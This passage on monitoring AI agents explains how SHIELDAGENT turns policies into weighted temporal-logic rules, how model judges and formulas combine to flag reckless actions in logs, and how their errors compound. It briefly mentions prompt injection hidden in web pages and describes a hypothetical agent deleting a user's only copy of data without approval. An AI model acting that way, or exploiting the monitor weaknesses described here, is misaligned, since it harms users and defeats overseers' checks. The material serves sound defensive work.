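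The rules for agents that work on websites often already exist in company handbooks and regulations. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) presents a system that turns such documents into temporal-logic rules. A language model extracts each policy, writes it as a formula, and replaces vague predicates with ones that a program or another model can observe to be true or false. Before an agent's action takes effect, the system looks up the rules for that kind of action, uses models and other tools to set the value of each predicate, and checks the action against the rules.

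Some of the extracted rules will be wrong, so Chen and colleagues give each one a learned weight instead of enforcing them all strictly. The probability of a situation is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules it satisfies. Suppose there is no backup and the only relevant rule is "delete only if there is a backup", with a weight of 2. Deleting breaks the rule and gets e⁰ = 1, while not deleting satisfies it and gets e² ≈ 7.4, so their probabilities are about 0.12 and 0.88. The system allows an action if its probability minus that of not acting is at least a threshold ε. Here the difference is −0.76, so with ε at −0.5 the system blocks the deletion. If the rule had a weight of 0.5, the difference would be −0.24 and the system would allow the deletion. Although the system starts from written policies and exact formulas, its decisions still depend on somebody's choice of ε.

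In tests on its developers' own collection of agent logs, the system found 90.1% of the broken rules, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%. It beat the best earlier method by 11.3%. The unsafe logs came from deliberate attacks, such as harmful instructions hidden in a web page. A merely careless agent may leave fewer obvious signs.

### "Acted recklessly with the user's data"

The request "show me where the agent acted recklessly with the user's data" doesn't name any events to put in order. Suppose two agents each delete a folder without making a backup. One user had written, "Delete the old exports, I don't need them." The other had only asked for more disk space, and the agent had just read a note in the folder saying that the folder was the only copy. Only the second agent was reckless, but both broke the backup rule. Their logs have the same trace under the predicates delete and backup, just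 as clips A and B do under lane-1, behind and crash.

A judge that reads both logs can probably tell them apart, since the evidence is in plain English. But "reckless" leaves open the same choices as "risky", and the judge makes those choices without reporting them. It has to decide whether a folder that the user could download again counts as a serious loss, and whether a vague request to "clean this up" counts as permission. The outcome may also bias its verdict, and so may the agent's own account of what it did, which is part of the log.

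Chen and colleagues' method of replacing vague predicates would push a developer towards a list of observable ones. Since recklessness in the legal sense depends on what the agent knew and whether the risk was justified, one could use, for deletions,

F(warned ∧ F(delete ∧ ¬approved)),

where "warned" is true when the agent reads that no other copy exists, and "approved" is true if the user has agreed to the deletion. The formula matches the second log and not the first. It doesn't match an agent that emails a customer list to a stranger, which would need a formula of its own, and no list of this kind is ever complete. A judge can help to extend it. Whenever the judge flags a log that no formula matches, a developer can read it and decide whether to add a new one.

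### Models for the predicates, logic for the order

Checking this formula takes both kinds of tool. A program can recognise most deletions from the tool calls, but only a model or a person can tell whether a message amounts to permission. The logic then checks whether the permissions and deletions occur in the required order.

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) show why this division is useful in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*. They used a small set of labelled trajectories to train a classifier to recognise simple properties, such as whether a simulated agent is at a red object or at a triangle. They then described tasks as sequences of these properties in a formal language. Agents learned to carry out sequences that never appeared in the labelled data, while methods for learning whole tasks directly from the data failed. The paper is about training agents, but a search tool could benefit in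 the same way. A developer would need labelled examples of "approved" and "warned", but not of every order in which they can occur.

The errors of the two parts combine in ways that depend on the formula, so a judge that is right about 95% of single steps can be nearly useless inside one. Suppose a log has 40 steps, and at each step a model has an independent 5% chance of reporting a property that is absent. With "eventually", one false report is enough for a match, so a log in which the property never occurs matches with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. With "always", one missed report prevents a match, so if the model misses the property at 5% of steps, again independently, a log in which it holds throughout matches only 13% of the time.

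Tying the model's answers to events that a program can recognise makes false matches less likely. In the formula for recklessness, approval matters only at deletions. If a log has two deletions and the user approved both, the model has two chances to make a mistake instead of 40, so the chance of a false match is at most about 10%. It is lower if the log contains no warning. However, the formula also misses some truly reckless logs. A reckless log with one warning and one deletion matches only if the model judges both correctly, which happens about 90% of the time.

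These figures assume independent errors, but a model that misreads an ambiguous message once will probably misread it again at the next step, so asking the same model several times helps little. A person can check its work quickly, because the formula determines which steps produced the match and the tool can display the warning, the deletion and the user's messages before the deletion. The reviewer reads those passages instead of the whole log, and can reject the match if "clean this up" gave permission to delete.
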